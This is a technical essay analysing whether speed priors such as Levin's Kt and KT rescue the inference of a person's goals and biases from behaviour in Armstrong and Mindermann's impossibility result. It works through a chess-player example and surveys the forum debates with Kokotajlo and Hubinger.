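The theorems about STRIPS, stochastic planning and n × n chess describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases in a whole class of problems grows as the problems get larger. They don't establish how much computation an individual problem needs. Chess on the usual 8 × 8 board, for example, is a single finite game, so a program containing a table of the best moves could in principle play it perfectly with one look-up per turn. The theorems don't rule out such a program, though it would be absurdly long.

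Many problems in a hard class are easy to solve. If the actions in a STRIPS problem never make a fact false and never require one to be false, a planner can apply every action it can until nothing new becomes true, then check whether it has reached the goal. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time in this case.

Worst cases can be far from any problem people face. Along with its linear-programming algorithm, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which means that the textbook version of the simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs, cannot always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample from the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and considers the result to have limited practical relevance.

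For Ann, the class consists of all the reward functions a perfect planner might receive, including the one that rewards only checkmate. But Kt and KT count only the time the planner takes on the reward function it is paired with. These results still allow a perfect planner to be fast on that function if its program detects that the function is easy and skips the search.

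## Does the penalty remove the perfect planner with a behaviour-encoding reward?

Armstrong's forum post paired a fully rational planner with a reward function that encodes the person's behaviour. A commenter under the repost expected this pair to be slow to compute, in which case a time penalty would remove it. But Kt and KT both score a pair by its lowest-scoring program, so the pair scores high only if every program for it does. Some programs for this pair are extremely slow, but others take hardly longer than Ann does.

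The figures for Ann in this section are calculations for the example and don't come from any of the papers.

### A planner that really searches

The most obvious program for a perfect planner tries every line of play and picks the best, which takes little code. Suppose it adds 200 bits, like any other wrapper in Ann's example, although a real planner would also need the rules of chess. The behaviour-encoding reward adds another 200 bits to Ann's program, so the pair is 1,000,400 bits long.

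The search is slower than the chess searches in the last section, where examining a line of play took one operation. Scoring one move takes a million operations, because the behaviour-encoding reward runs Ann's whole program on the position and checks whether it chooses that move. The planner must score every move Ann could make in every position it reaches. Looking ten half-moves ahead takes about 7.9 × 10^13 scores and 7.9 × 10^19 operations, or 66 bits under Kt. Looking eighty half-moves ahead, to the end of a typical game, comes to 425 bits.

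A more efficient search could use the fact that no score is higher than 1. Once it has found a way for Ann to earn 1 at every turn, it can skip her alternatives. It still has to follow all of her opponent's replies, which leaves about 225 bits for a whole game. Value iteration over all legal positions lowers this to about 173 bits.

KT effectively rules out all these methods for a whole game, since even value iteration adds more than 10^52 bits. Under Kt, value iteration adds about 153 bits more than Ann's own running time does, which makes it about 10^46 times less likely than an equally long program that runs at Ann's speed. The commenter was therefore right about planners that search.

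### One run for each legal move

The greedy planner gets Ann's policy from the same reward function without looking ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that this policy is optimal for that reward, so a perfect planner would make the same moves.

In chess, this requires the extra assumption that Ann also earns 1 for whatever she does after the game, such as shaking hands and putting the pieces away. If the rewards stopped at checkmate, a perfect planner would delay winning to collect more of them, and the two planners would act differently. Ann's policy covers every situation, so we can assume that the rewards continue after the game.

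The greedy planner is fast compared with a search, but it repeats a lot of work. Armstrong and Mindermann concede in their Appendix A that it runs the policy once for every available action, which they call "very inefficient". Ann has 35 legal moves, so the planner runs her program 35 times and uses 35 million operations. This adds about 5 bits to her program's time penalty under Kt, but 34 million bits under KT.

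Real chess programs show the same difference. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on positions from 10 million games, using evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. One type of network estimates how good a particular move is, so choosing the best move requires running it for every legal move, about 30 times per position. Another type predicts Stockfish's choice directly and needs only one run.

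The greedy planner can avoid some of its work. Since no reward exceeds 1, it can stop as soon as it finds a move that scores 1, and this gives the right answer for every reward function. If Ann's move is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the planner runs her program 18 times on average. KT then adds 17 million bits instead of 34 million, which is still far more than the length of her program.

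The penalty also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose someone writes a ten-word reply using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. If the whole reply is one action, there are 10^30 possible actions, and scoring them all adds about 100 bits under Kt. If each word is a separate action, the planner scores 1,000 words at each of ten steps, which adds only 10 bits. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, no planner can score them all. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as a reason to train a separate network that proposes the action. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the problem by assuming a finite set of actions.

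So Kt hardly penalises the greedy pair when there are few actions, while KT penalises it heavily. To show that KT also fails to rule out the pair, we need a program that runs Ann's policy only once.

### Proposition 10

Armstrong and Mindermann sketch such a program in the proof of their Proposition 10. They start from the simplest program for the policy and add a wrapper, W. W receives a situation and an action, runs the policy on the situation, and returns 1 if the policy chooses that action and 0 otherwise. The wrapped program therefore computes the behaviour-encoding reward.

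They then add a check to the greedy planner and call the result W′. W′ receives the code of a reward function and checks whether that code consists of the wrapper W around some other program. If so, W′ extracts the inner program, runs it once on the current situation, and returns the resulting action. If not, W′ runs the ordinary greedy planner.

W′ always chooses the same action as the greedy planner. When the code has the form of W around a program, only the action that program chooses scores 1, so the greedy planner would choose it too. This requires the inner program to choose a legal action, as Ann's does. When the code has any other form, W′ is the greedy planner. The pair therefore takes hardly longer to run than the policy alone, and is only slightly longer as a program.

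The same method works for the reversed greedy pair, with a wrapper that returns −1 instead of 1. When the planner recognises this wrapper, it can again run Ann's program once and play the result.

In Ann's example, the check adds 200 bits to the description. If recognising the wrapper takes 1,000 operations, the check lowers the time penalty by nearly 34 million bits under KT but by only 5 under Kt. The version of the pair with the lowest Kt is therefore still the one that runs her program 35 times. The repair only matters if the time penalty is much heavier than Levin's.

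Armstrong and Mindermann state the proposition for the greedy planner, but a perfect planner that searches can also run the check first. An action chosen by the inner program earns 1 at every step, and any other action loses a point that later actions cannot recover. So the inner program's choice is optimal, and the perfect planner can return it without searching. For reward functions in any other form, the planner still searches.

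The table compares these programs, assuming that each wrapper, check or basic planner takes 200 bits and that the reversed greedy pair needs two more wrappers than the greedy pair. For comparison, Ann's program alone scores 1,000,020 under Kt and 2,000,000 under KT.

| Program for the pair | Length in bits | Operations per move | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, full search of a game | 1,000,400 | 10^128 | 1,000,825 | 10^128 |
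| Perfect planner with the check | 1,000,600 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,620 | 2,001,600 |
| Greedy planner, one score at a time | 1,000,400 | 35,000,000 | 1,000,425 | 36,000,400 |
| Greedy planner with the check | 1,000,600 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,620 | 2,001,600 |
| Reversed greedy, one score at a time | 1,000,800 | 35,000,000 | 1,000,825 | 36,000,800 |
| Reversed greedy with the check | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,020 | 2,002,000 |

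With the check, all three pairs have a KT score within about 0.1% of that of Ann's program alone. The full search adds about as much to the Kt score as the two wrappers that reverse the greedy pair, even though no computer could ever finish the search.

### Does the planner have to see the code?

The check works only if the planner can read the reward function's source code, and Armstrong and Mindermann say the proposition needs this assumption. A planner that can only query the reward function for scores cannot detect the wrapper. It finds that one move scores 1 and the other 34 score 0, but it cannot infer the scores in the next position from this.

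Planners in machine learning usually have to work this way. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that a learning agent typically receives its reward function as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. But someone wrote the function and could show the agent the code. They designed a format for reward functions that shows the agent the stages of a task. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering coffee can see that it must first fetch the coffee and then take it to the office. In their experiments, agents that could use this structure learned from less experience. So when building a machine, it is reasonable to let its planner read the code to save work.

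Proposition 10 uses the code only to save time, not to give the planner extra information about Ann, since the greedy planner would choose the same move without it. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) proves that, in a wide range of settings, the only usable information a program for a function adds to the function's values is an upper limit on the length of the function's shortest program. This result concerns what a computer can find out eventually, however long it takes, so it doesn't limit how much time the code can save.

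A planner that reads a reward function's code could also choose different actions for two programs that give the same scores. Its choices would then depend on how the function is written as well as on what the person wants, so it would not be a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. W′ avoids this problem because the check affects only its speed.

The greedy pair doesn't need the assumption, though the paper doesn't make this argument. The reward program can take a position and return a list of scores for all legal moves. It runs Ann's program once, then writes a 1 next to her move and a 0 next to each of the others. The ordinary greedy planner picks the move with the highest score without seeing the code. If making and reading the list takes 1,000 operations, the pair scores 1,000,420 under Kt and 2,001,400 under KT, slightly less than with the check. The reversed pair can use a list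 in the same way.

Returning all the scores together is standard practice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a network that plays video games and has a separate output for each action. Earlier designs took the action as an input, so they needed a separate run for each one. The textbook code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one output per action, with six outputs for a game with six actions, and the agent usually picks the action with the largest output. These networks estimate long-run value instead of immediate reward, but returning all the scores together reduces computation in the same way.

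Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of running time seems to allow this, since it doesn't require the planner to request one score at a time. Even if it did, the reward program could store Ann's move after the first request and reuse it for the other 34, as long as programs are allowed to keep data in memory between requests.

A perfect planner needs more than a list of scores for the current moves, however. Suppose the scores are 1 for Ann's move and 0 for every other move. Another reward function could give the same scores in this position, but have Ann's move lead to a loss of one point on her next turn and some other move lead to a gain of one point. With a discount factor of 0.99, Ann's move would then be worth 0.01 and the other move 0.99. A planner that used only the current scores would choose the same move under both reward functions, and would be wrong under one of them.

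A perfect planner that cannot read the code therefore has to look ahead. The time penalty removes such a planner under KT and makes it much less likely than the greedy planner under Kt. So the penalty's effect on Armstrong's original pair depends on whether planners may read source code, which makes almost no difference to the greedy pair.

### Is it still the perfect planner?

Someone might object that a perfect planner with a shortcut added is no longer a perfect planner, because when it receives Ann's behaviour-encoding reward, it just runs her program without using its search code.

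By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, a program that takes a shortcut still implements the same planner if it returns the same policy for every reward function. Similarly, a calculator that returns 0 as soon as it reads a factor of 0 still multiplies correctly. The pair's Kt and KT will therefore reflect any shortcut that lowers them.

We could instead choose a particular program and measure its running time, but then we would have to decide which program represents the real planner. If we banned shortcuts, we would need to explain why alpha-beta pruning is acceptable, since it also skips work that cannot change the answer. Perhaps the difference is that pruning helps with many reward functions, while the check in W′ helps only with those written in one form. This difference is a matter of degree, and a time penalty on a single reward function does not measure it.

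Some programs also plan well without searching. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate the value of chess moves. Without explicit search, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It had learned from 15.3 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish, which does search. The researchers report that the network could not fully match Stockfish. A perfect network of this kind would be a fast but very long program for the perfect planner. Even at one bit per parameter it would add 270 million bits, but under KT that is very little compared with a full search.

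The objection is stronger if an explanation is supposed to describe how Ann thinks, because a program that runs her habits does not show that she searches through lines of play. But then the observer would be comparing the program with what happens in her brain, and her policy contains no information about that.

### Timing the planner on other goals

A shortcut for one reward function is less useful if the penalty depends on the planner's running time on many reward functions. We could use its longest running time over all reward functions, counting each request for a score as one step. The penalty would then include the time a perfect planner spends searching, because the check does not help when a reward function isn't in the right form. This penalty would be the same as for the chess searches in the last section, at most a few hundred bits under Kt but enormous under KT.

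Using an average instead requires a weight for each reward function. One natural choice gives a reward program of l bits a weight of 2^−l. The programs that begin with a particular 200-bit wrapper then have a total weight of about 2^−200, so the check in W′ would almost never apply and would barely reduce the average.

A theorem in Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) supports this more generally. Suppose that inputs with shorter descriptions are more likely, and that a fast algorithm for some yes-or-no problem rarely fails on inputs drawn in this way. If the problem is solvable at all, the algorithm can fail on only finitely many inputs, because "the first input of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description. That input is therefore fairly likely, and failing on it would make the algorithm's failure rate too high. So a perfect planner cannot achieve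 a low average computing time on a hard class of problems just by being fast when the goals are simple. The theorem is about problems of growing size, so it does not give a figure for Ann's single chessboard.

An algorithm's average running time can also be small on one computer and exponential on a slower one. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, which takes 2^n. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is small. But on a computer that needs the square of the number of steps, the average is exponential, because the slow input takes 2^(2n) steps. The usual solution, due to Levin, is to ask how quickly slow inputs become rarer as the running time grows, instead of averaging running times.

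Either way, timing the planner on many reward functions penalises the perfect planner for the work it would do on other goals. It barely penalises the greedy planner or its reversal, because neither needs more than 35 scores in any position, whatever the goal. The greedy planner is also paired with the same behaviour-encoding reward as Armstrong's perfect planner, so removing the perfect planner makes no practical difference to an AI that maximises the inferred reward.

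Counting each request as one step even makes the greedy pair look better than it should. Ann's million operations are inside the reward function, so running her whole program counts as a single step. The pair is penalised for 35 steps, while an explanation that puts her thinking in the planner is penalised for all of her operations. Adding the reward program's running time separately would correct this, but with all the scores in one list, the pair would still take hardly longer than Ann's own program.

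The penalty also applies to the intended planner, because looking ahead takes time. According to *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), people limit how far ahead they plan, drop unpromising options early, and use rough estimates of value to guide their search. These habits shorten planning but don't eliminate it. Suppose the intended account is that Ann considers three moves on each side's turn and looks four half-moves ahead. She then examines 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions, even if finding the three candidates takes no time. If each position takes one step, the intended planner needs more than three times as many steps as the greedy planner. This adds less than two bits under Kt and 85 bits under KT. If she looks eight half-moves ahead, she examines 9,840 positions, and the difference grows to about 8 bits under Kt and 9,805 under KT. Timing planners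 on more goals thus penalises explanations in which the person thinks ahead, even when the person really does.

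## Does a planner that only replays the behaviour survive the penalty?

The replay planner never looks ahead and takes no longer to run than Ann's own program, so it has no extra running time to penalise. The part of Proposition 10 that covers this planner doesn't assume that planners can read source code. A slightly longer argument shows that the intended pair can never score better than the replay pair by more than a small constant, however heavy the time penalty is.

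That longer argument and the figures for Ann are worked out for this example and don't come from any of the papers.

### Running time of the replay pair

A program for the replay pair's zero reward function is only a few bits long. The planner's program is the best available program for the policy, plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. Because the planner never calls the reward program, that program adds no running time. If a_π is the program for the policy, the pair therefore has

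length = l(a_π) + a constant, time = t(a_π) + a constant.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the pair's Kt and KT are close to those of the policy itself. For Ann, the pair adds a 200-bit wrapper to her program and takes the same million operations. It scores 1,000,220 under Kt and 2,000,200 under KT, each 200 more than her program alone.

To show that the replay pair is among the least complex, one also has to show that no other compatible pair is much less complex than the policy. The paper's proof sketch omits this short step.

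### The policy inside the intended pair

We can build a program Q from any program a_p for the intended planner and any program a_R for the intended reward function. Q takes a situation as input and runs a_p on it. Whenever a_p calls the reward function, Q runs a_R and returns the score to a_p. When a_p returns an action, Q outputs it.

Since the pair is compatible, Q outputs Ann's move in every situation, which makes it a program for her policy. It is as long as a_p and a_R together, plus a little code to connect them, and takes about as long to run. Now put Q inside a replay planner. For each of the three measures, this gives

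cost of the replay pair ≤ cost of the intended pair + c,

where c doesn't depend on how long or slow the intended pair is. In Ann's case c is about 400 bits, one wrapper to connect the programs and another to ignore the reward function.

A replay planner can contain the whole intended explanation. It can compute Ann's moves from her real goal and biases, even though the reward function paired with it is zero. Anything that makes the intended pair shorter or faster does the same for this replay planner. The argument doesn't depend on the logarithm in Kt. It holds for any penalty that hardly changes when a program becomes slightly longer and slower. It also holds for a deadline, unless the intended pair finishes only a few steps before time runs out.

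There are two conditions. First, the penalty has to include the time that the reward program takes, or the intended pair could do most of its computation there with almost no penalty. Second, connecting the programs must not slow them down much. Halving Q's speed would raise its Kt by only one bit, but if Q takes a million operations, its KT would rise by a million. Ordinary programming languages let one program call another without such a slowdown.

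The intended pair could still have a lower Kt by up to c. Whether a difference that small matters is a separate question, because Kt itself is defined only up to a constant. Levin proved in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) that some machine gives the lowest Kt for every object to within an additive constant, and Kt values can differ by that much between such machines.

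Timing the planner on many reward functions doesn't help rule out the replay planner, although it penalised the perfect planner heavily. The replay planner takes the same time on every reward function, so its longest time equals its average. The intended planner takes about that long on Ann's actual goal, so its longest time is at least about the same.

### Summing over programs

The speed prior adds up contributions from every program, so comparing only the best program for each pair is not enough. The intended pair might have an enormous number of programs that are each slightly worse than its best one.

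Suppose we take the formula that Filan and colleagues proved for Schmidhuber's prior, 2^(−2l)/t, and apply it to pairs, adding the lengths of the two programs. Every way of writing the intended pair can be turned into a replay program by the construction above. Different ways give different replay programs, because one can read the two original programs back out of the result. Each replay program is at most c bits longer and a few steps slower, so it contributes at least about 2^(−2c) times as much. Adding everything up,

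S(replay pair) ≥ about 2^(−2c) × S(intended pair).

If c is 400 bits, the gap is at most 800 bits out of a total of about two million. Under the variant that counts length only once, the gap is at most 400 bits.

The sum favours the replay pair because the programs for that pair include one for every way of writing any compatible pair, such as the intended, greedy or sign-flipped pair. They also include all those that produce Ann's moves without containing a planner or a reward function.

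### Habits and stored answers

A heavier time penalty can make the replay pair score far better than the intended pair. Ann presumably got her habits from practice. Suppose the intended explanation is that she wants to win, and that her planner plays 10,000 practice games, keeps the habits that led to wins, and then plays by habit. At 40 moves per game and a million operations per move, the practice takes 4 × 10^11 operations. To compare only the running times, assume that the intended pair is exactly as long as the replay pair.

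A program that works out one of Ann's moves from her goal has to go through all of the practice first. Its penalty is therefore about 19 bits higher than the replay pair's under Kt and 400 billion bits higher under KT. If the penalty covers the whole policy and the program is allowed to store its habits, the practice counts only once. The difference under Kt then disappears, but the difference under KT is still 400 billion bits.

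The intended planner could be made about as fast as the replay planner by storing a copy of the finished habits and returning it whenever the planner is given the code of the reward function for winning. But a planner has to return a policy for every reward function, so it would still need the practice program for all the other goals Ann might have had. With both included, the pair would be about 2,000,400 bits long and have a KT of about 3,001,400. The replay planner doesn't need the practice program, because it returns the same policy for every goal. Its pair therefore has a KT about a million bits lower, even though it is as long as the intended pair without the stored habits.

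In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers whether speed penalties could help select safe machine-learning models. One of his objections is that if the bias towards speed is strong enough, "you just get a lookup table that memorizes everything". He concludes that a useful speed penalty also needs a substantial penalty for length. Similarly, he argues that a model with memory can store its training objective instead of working it out every time, so the penalty covers only the time needed to look up the answer.

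A complete table of Ann's moves would need about five bits for each legal position, or 2.5 × 10^45 bits in total. Suppose looking up a move takes 1,000 operations. If the penalty is one bit per operation and applies to a single move, the table does far worse than Ann's program, because it saves only 999,000 operations. It would do better if the penalty were more than 2.5 × 10^39 bits per operation. But if the KT penalty covers the whole policy, the table does far better. Running Ann's program in every position takes about 4.8 × 10^50 operations, while the table's length and look-ups together come to about a thousandth of that.

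Smaller tables can become worthwhile much sooner. Suppose that 100 opening positions account for a tenth of Ann's moves, and that storing each one with her reply takes 200 bits. The table adds 20,000 bits but saves nearly 100,000 operations per move on average, so it lowers average-time KT. Under Kt, the time saved offsets only about 0.15 of those bits.

Hubinger also worries that memorised answers are useless for inputs outside the table. A table of Ann's complete policy avoids this problem because it is right in every position, but nothing in it describes what she wants.

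A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that looking up an entry in a table takes time. In a circuit, a table with n entries needs about log n layers of logic gates, which is about 148 for the chess table. Signals also take time to travel. A cube with one cell per position would be about 8 × 10^14 cells wide, and a signal moving one cell per operation would take far longer to cross it than Ann takes to choose a move. The commenter proposed a prior based on physical constraints of this kind. It would rule out the giant table, but not a replay planner that runs Ann's compact program.

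Circuits also avoid the need to choose how many bits each step should add to the penalty. Hubinger suggests using circuit size, the number of gates, which penalises long descriptions and long computations together. This measure is similar to KT. Allender, Grochow and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems*, define the KT of a string as the length of a description plus the time it takes to produce any single bit of the string. For a policy written out as a string, this means timing one answer at a time. According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), the machine can jump to any part of the description, so it can consult a long table without reading all of it. According to the same paper, KT and circuit size are each bounded by a fixed polynomial in the other, apart from a small correction for the number of inputs.

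The replay pair does well by this measure too. We can build a circuit for Ann's policy by taking the intended planner's circuit and wiring in a copy of the reward function's circuit wherever it needs a score. If every copy counts towards the size of the intended pair, the replay pair is no larger.

### Chess programs without search

Chess programmers have tried replacing search with a fast policy. Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on Stockfish evaluations that would have taken about 8,864 days to compute on a single processor. Their largest searchless network was rated 2895 in online games against humans but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) therefore prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" for such networks.

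Later networks are stronger and need less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games played by an engine that used search. Choosing the network's favourite move takes one run and about 7.6 billion operations, and this version reached a rating of 2374. Another version, which evaluates the position after every legal move, reached 2466 with an estimated 152 billion operations. The first version is like replaying a policy, and the second is like the greedy planner. The second uses 20 times as much computation, which adds about four bits to the penalty under Kt and 144 billion under KT.

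Miłosz and colleagues then trained the released network further by having it play against itself without search. The share of test puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

However, a fast policy trained to imitate a search usually makes different moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a small network rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and only 1,658 without search. A compatible pair has to reproduce the observed policy exactly, so the network alone could not replace the player that searches. A replay planner for that player might also have to search, though it still wouldn't need to use a reward function. Ann's case is simpler because she already follows the fast policy.

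The best predictor of human players in general may not need search either. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network to predict which move a person of a given rating will play. It was right 57.1% of the time without searching, compared with 55.9% for an earlier, larger model that did search. The network is in effect an imperfect replay planner, which predicts people's moves without a separate account of their goals.

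### Reversing the intended pair

Proposition 10 doesn't include the sign-flip of the intended pair, in which Ann wants to lose and plans so badly that she wins. The flipped pair also survives a time penalty.

The simplest programs for the reversed pair run the original ones and change the sign of each score twice, once when the reward function returns it and once when the planner receives it. Each request for a score therefore takes two extra operations, so q requests raise the running time from t to t + 2q.

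Asking for a score and returning it already takes at least two operations, so the extra operations can at most double the running time, which adds one bit to Kt. In practice they add far less. If computing a score takes 2,000 operations, the running time rises by at most 0.1%, which adds at most about 0.0014 bits to Kt. The two wrappers also add 400 bits of length, with or without a time penalty. Reversing the pair again gives back the original, so neither version can have a much lower Kt than the other.

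The extra operations could matter more under KT, but a programmer can avoid them. If Ann's planner checks the result of each of its 10,000 practice games, they add 20,000 bits, which would make the reversed pair extremely improbable. To avoid them, the programmer can make the reward function give −1 for a win and 1 for a loss, and make the planner keep the habits that led to low scores instead of high ones. The two programs are then about as long and as fast as the originals.

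Timing the planner on other goals doesn't separate the pairs either. The reversed planner does the same work on any reward function as the original does on its negative, so their longest running times differ only by the time it takes to flip the signs.

### Other repairs to the measure

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising the complexity of only one part of the pair. If the penalty applies only to the reward function, the replay pair has the lowest penalty, because its reward function is zero. If it applies only to the planner, the greedy pair and its reversal have the lowest penalty, because their reward functions contain all the information about Ann.

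Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, because one part of each is trivial. But Armstrong and Mindermann say that most such suggestions they had heard came from a wish to escape their result and were not based on an understanding of planners and rewards. The rule could also exclude the intended pair, since there is no obvious reason why a person's goals should be as complex as their mistakes. The goal of winning at chess fits into a few pages of rules, while Ann's habits take up a million bits.

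They also give a counterexample that uses any simple rule to divide situations into two groups, with the replay pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. For Ann, the rule could be based on the colour of her pieces. When she plays White, the planner replays her moves and the reward is zero. When she plays Black, the reward function encodes her moves and the planner is greedy. By choosing other rules, one can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion one likes.

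This works best if Ann's habits with White and Black have nothing in common. Then each half takes 500,000 bits, and the pair is hardly longer than her program. If the two halves share 800,000 bits of habits and each has another 100,000, each program has to include the shared part, so the total is about 1,800,000 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their pair may not be the simplest balanced one, but see no reason to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler.

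Cutting Ann's program in half, instead of dividing the positions, avoids the duplication. The planner contains the first 500,000 bits. The other 500,000 are the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, which the reward function gives to every action in every situation. The planner looks up the reward of one action, appends its digits to the first half and runs the resulting program. (If another reward function's digits don't produce a legal move within a set time, the planner plays the first legal move on its list.) The two parts are equally complex, and the pair needs only two wrappers. But every action has the same reward, so an AI maximising it would get no more guidance than from the zero function.

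### Ann's pairs compared

The following table assumes that each wrapper or check takes 200 bits and that the greedy planners have a list of scores. The figures for dividing by colour assume that Ann's habits as White and as Black have nothing in common. The intended account is the one with 10,000 practice games, and its length without stored habits is assumed to match that of the replay pair.

| Pair or program | Length in bits | Operations per move | Kt | KT |
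|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's program alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | 2,000,000 |
| Replay planner, zero reward | 1,000,200 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,220 | 2,000,200 |
| Greedy planner, behaviour-encoding reward | 1,000,400 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,420 | 2,001,400 |
| Reversed greedy pair | 1,000,800 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,820 | 2,001,800 |
| Perfect planner, full search | 1,000,400 | 10^128 | 1,000,825 | 10^128 |
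| Perfect planner with source-code check | 1,000,600 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,620 | 2,001,600 |
| Positions divided by colour | 1,000,800 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,820 | 2,001,800 |
| Program cut in half | 1,000,400 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,421 | 2,500,400 |
| Intended account, practice from scratch | 1,000,200 | 4 × 10^11 | 1,000,239 | 4 × 10^11 |
| Intended account with stored habits | 2,000,400 | 1,001,000 | 2,000,420 | 3,001,400 |
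| Sign-flip of the intended account, from scratch | 1,000,600 | 4 × 10^11 | 1,000,639 | 4 × 10^11 |

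## Could the intended explanation still be the cheapest one?

The three degenerate pairs all contain Ann's policy, so each is slightly longer than the shortest program for it. But Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a forum reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper that this program could itself be the intended planner running on the intended reward function. If the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour is to start from what they want and apply their biases, then every degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer than it.

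The *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* is Kokotajlo's name for the claim that no route to the policy is simpler than the intended pair. He doesn't believe it, but he objected that the paper gives little reason to think it false.

For Ann, the hypothesis would mean that her million-bit program consists of a planner, a reward function and a 200-bit wrapper that connects them. The intended pair would then be 999,800 bits long, which is the least that any compatible pair can be. The replay pair would still be 1,000,200 bits long and the greedy pair 1,000,400. An observer who went through the compatible pairs from the shortest upwards would find the intended one first. (These figures, and the others for Ann in this section, are calculations for the example and don't come from the forum thread or the papers.)

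This hypothesis is consistent with everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Their theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are at most a constant longer than the shortest pair, but it doesn't show which pair is shortest. The hypothesis conflicts only with their conjecture that the intended pair is much longer.

### A short program that runs for too long

Kokotajlo suspected that the hypothesis fails if only length counts. He imagined another universe with fairly simple laws, whose inhabitants simulate our universe. They then write down a particular person's policy in big flaming letters. A program could simulate their universe until the letters appear, then read off the policy. This program might be shorter than any that works the way the person's brain does, since it needs only the simple laws and a way to recognise the letters.

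Kokotajlo thought that something like a speed prior would be better suited to identifying how a human mind works, because the mind is finite. In the speed version of his hypothesis, the intended pair has the lowest combined penalty for length and running time of all the ways to generate the policy. He said that a speed prior might not work either.

Whether a time penalty removes the flaming letters depends on how steeply the penalty grows with running time. Suppose, contrary to the earlier assumption about Ann, that a 900,000-bit program of this kind produces her policy in 10^200 operations. KT penalises it by 10^200 bits, which rules it out. Under Kt, however, the running time adds only 664 bits, so the program scores 900,664, almost 100,000 less than Ann's own program. Schmidhuber's speed prior favours it even more because it counts length twice. To score worse than Ann's program under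 Kt, the simulation would have to take about 10^30,000 times as long. Kokotajlo's example therefore calls for a much heavier penalty than the speed prior he had in mind.

But a heavier penalty on time can rule out the intended pair. In the account where Ann got her habits from 10,000 practice games, KT adds 400 billion bits to the intended pair for the practice, so the speed version is false however short the pair is. Under Kt, the practice adds only 19 bits more than replaying the finished habits, so a pair with a 400-bit lead would still be ahead. A deadline seems to suit Kokotajlo's reasoning better than either measure, because a limit of 10^15 operations leaves enough time for the practice games but not for the simulated universe.

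Hubinger describes a similar dependence on length in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, which considers how to get a model to report what it knows. The model might learn to translate its knowledge into answers, or to imitate the answers a human would give. Hubinger knows of many terms that help the translator more than the imitator when added to a simplicity prior, but of none that works without the simplicity prior. These terms therefore don't solve the problem if the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the imitator. Ann's intended pair is in a worse position than the translator, because the replay pair can copy whatever makes the intended pair fast.

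### Do the biases cost extra?

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Armstrong first pointed out that Appendix A already extends the argument to speed priors, directly for the replay pair and with the assumption about source code for the other two. Kokotajlo agreed that the construction carries over. But it only shows that the degenerate pairs get about the same penalty as the policy, and if the speed version is true, so does the intended pair.

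Armstrong's other answer was that the intended pair specifies which of a person's behaviours are mistakes, which the policy alone does not. Under the intended pair, for example, anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias, but paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information. Under the replay and greedy pairs the person never errs, and under the reversed greedy pair they err by the same amount every time.

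*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an early version of the paper, turned this into a theorem. It defined a function that measures the person's error in each situation. A short program can compute both the policy and these errors from the intended pair. So if describing the policy and the error function together takes sufficiently more bits than describing the policy alone, the intended pair must be longer than each of the three degenerate pairs.

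In the thread, Armstrong explained the idea with two compressed files, each as small as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and perhaps a small blank one. The second unpacks into the same picture and a large, complicated one. Unless the complicated picture can be worked out from the shared one, the second file has to be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy and the complicated one for the facts about bias.

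Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward function, so the biases come with it and add almost no complexity. He also doubted that containing more information makes something more complex. The phrase "twenty 9s" is shorter than the number it describes, yet someone could find extra information in it, such as how to spell "twenty". Armstrong answered that this information comes from looking inside the description, whereas he was using only its two outputs, the planner and the reward function.

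Armstrong's distinction is sound, but it doesn't fix the argument about the files. He conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy. The exchange on this point ended with him adding that someone would need to support this claim, and that the fact that nobody has found such a method is evidence against it.

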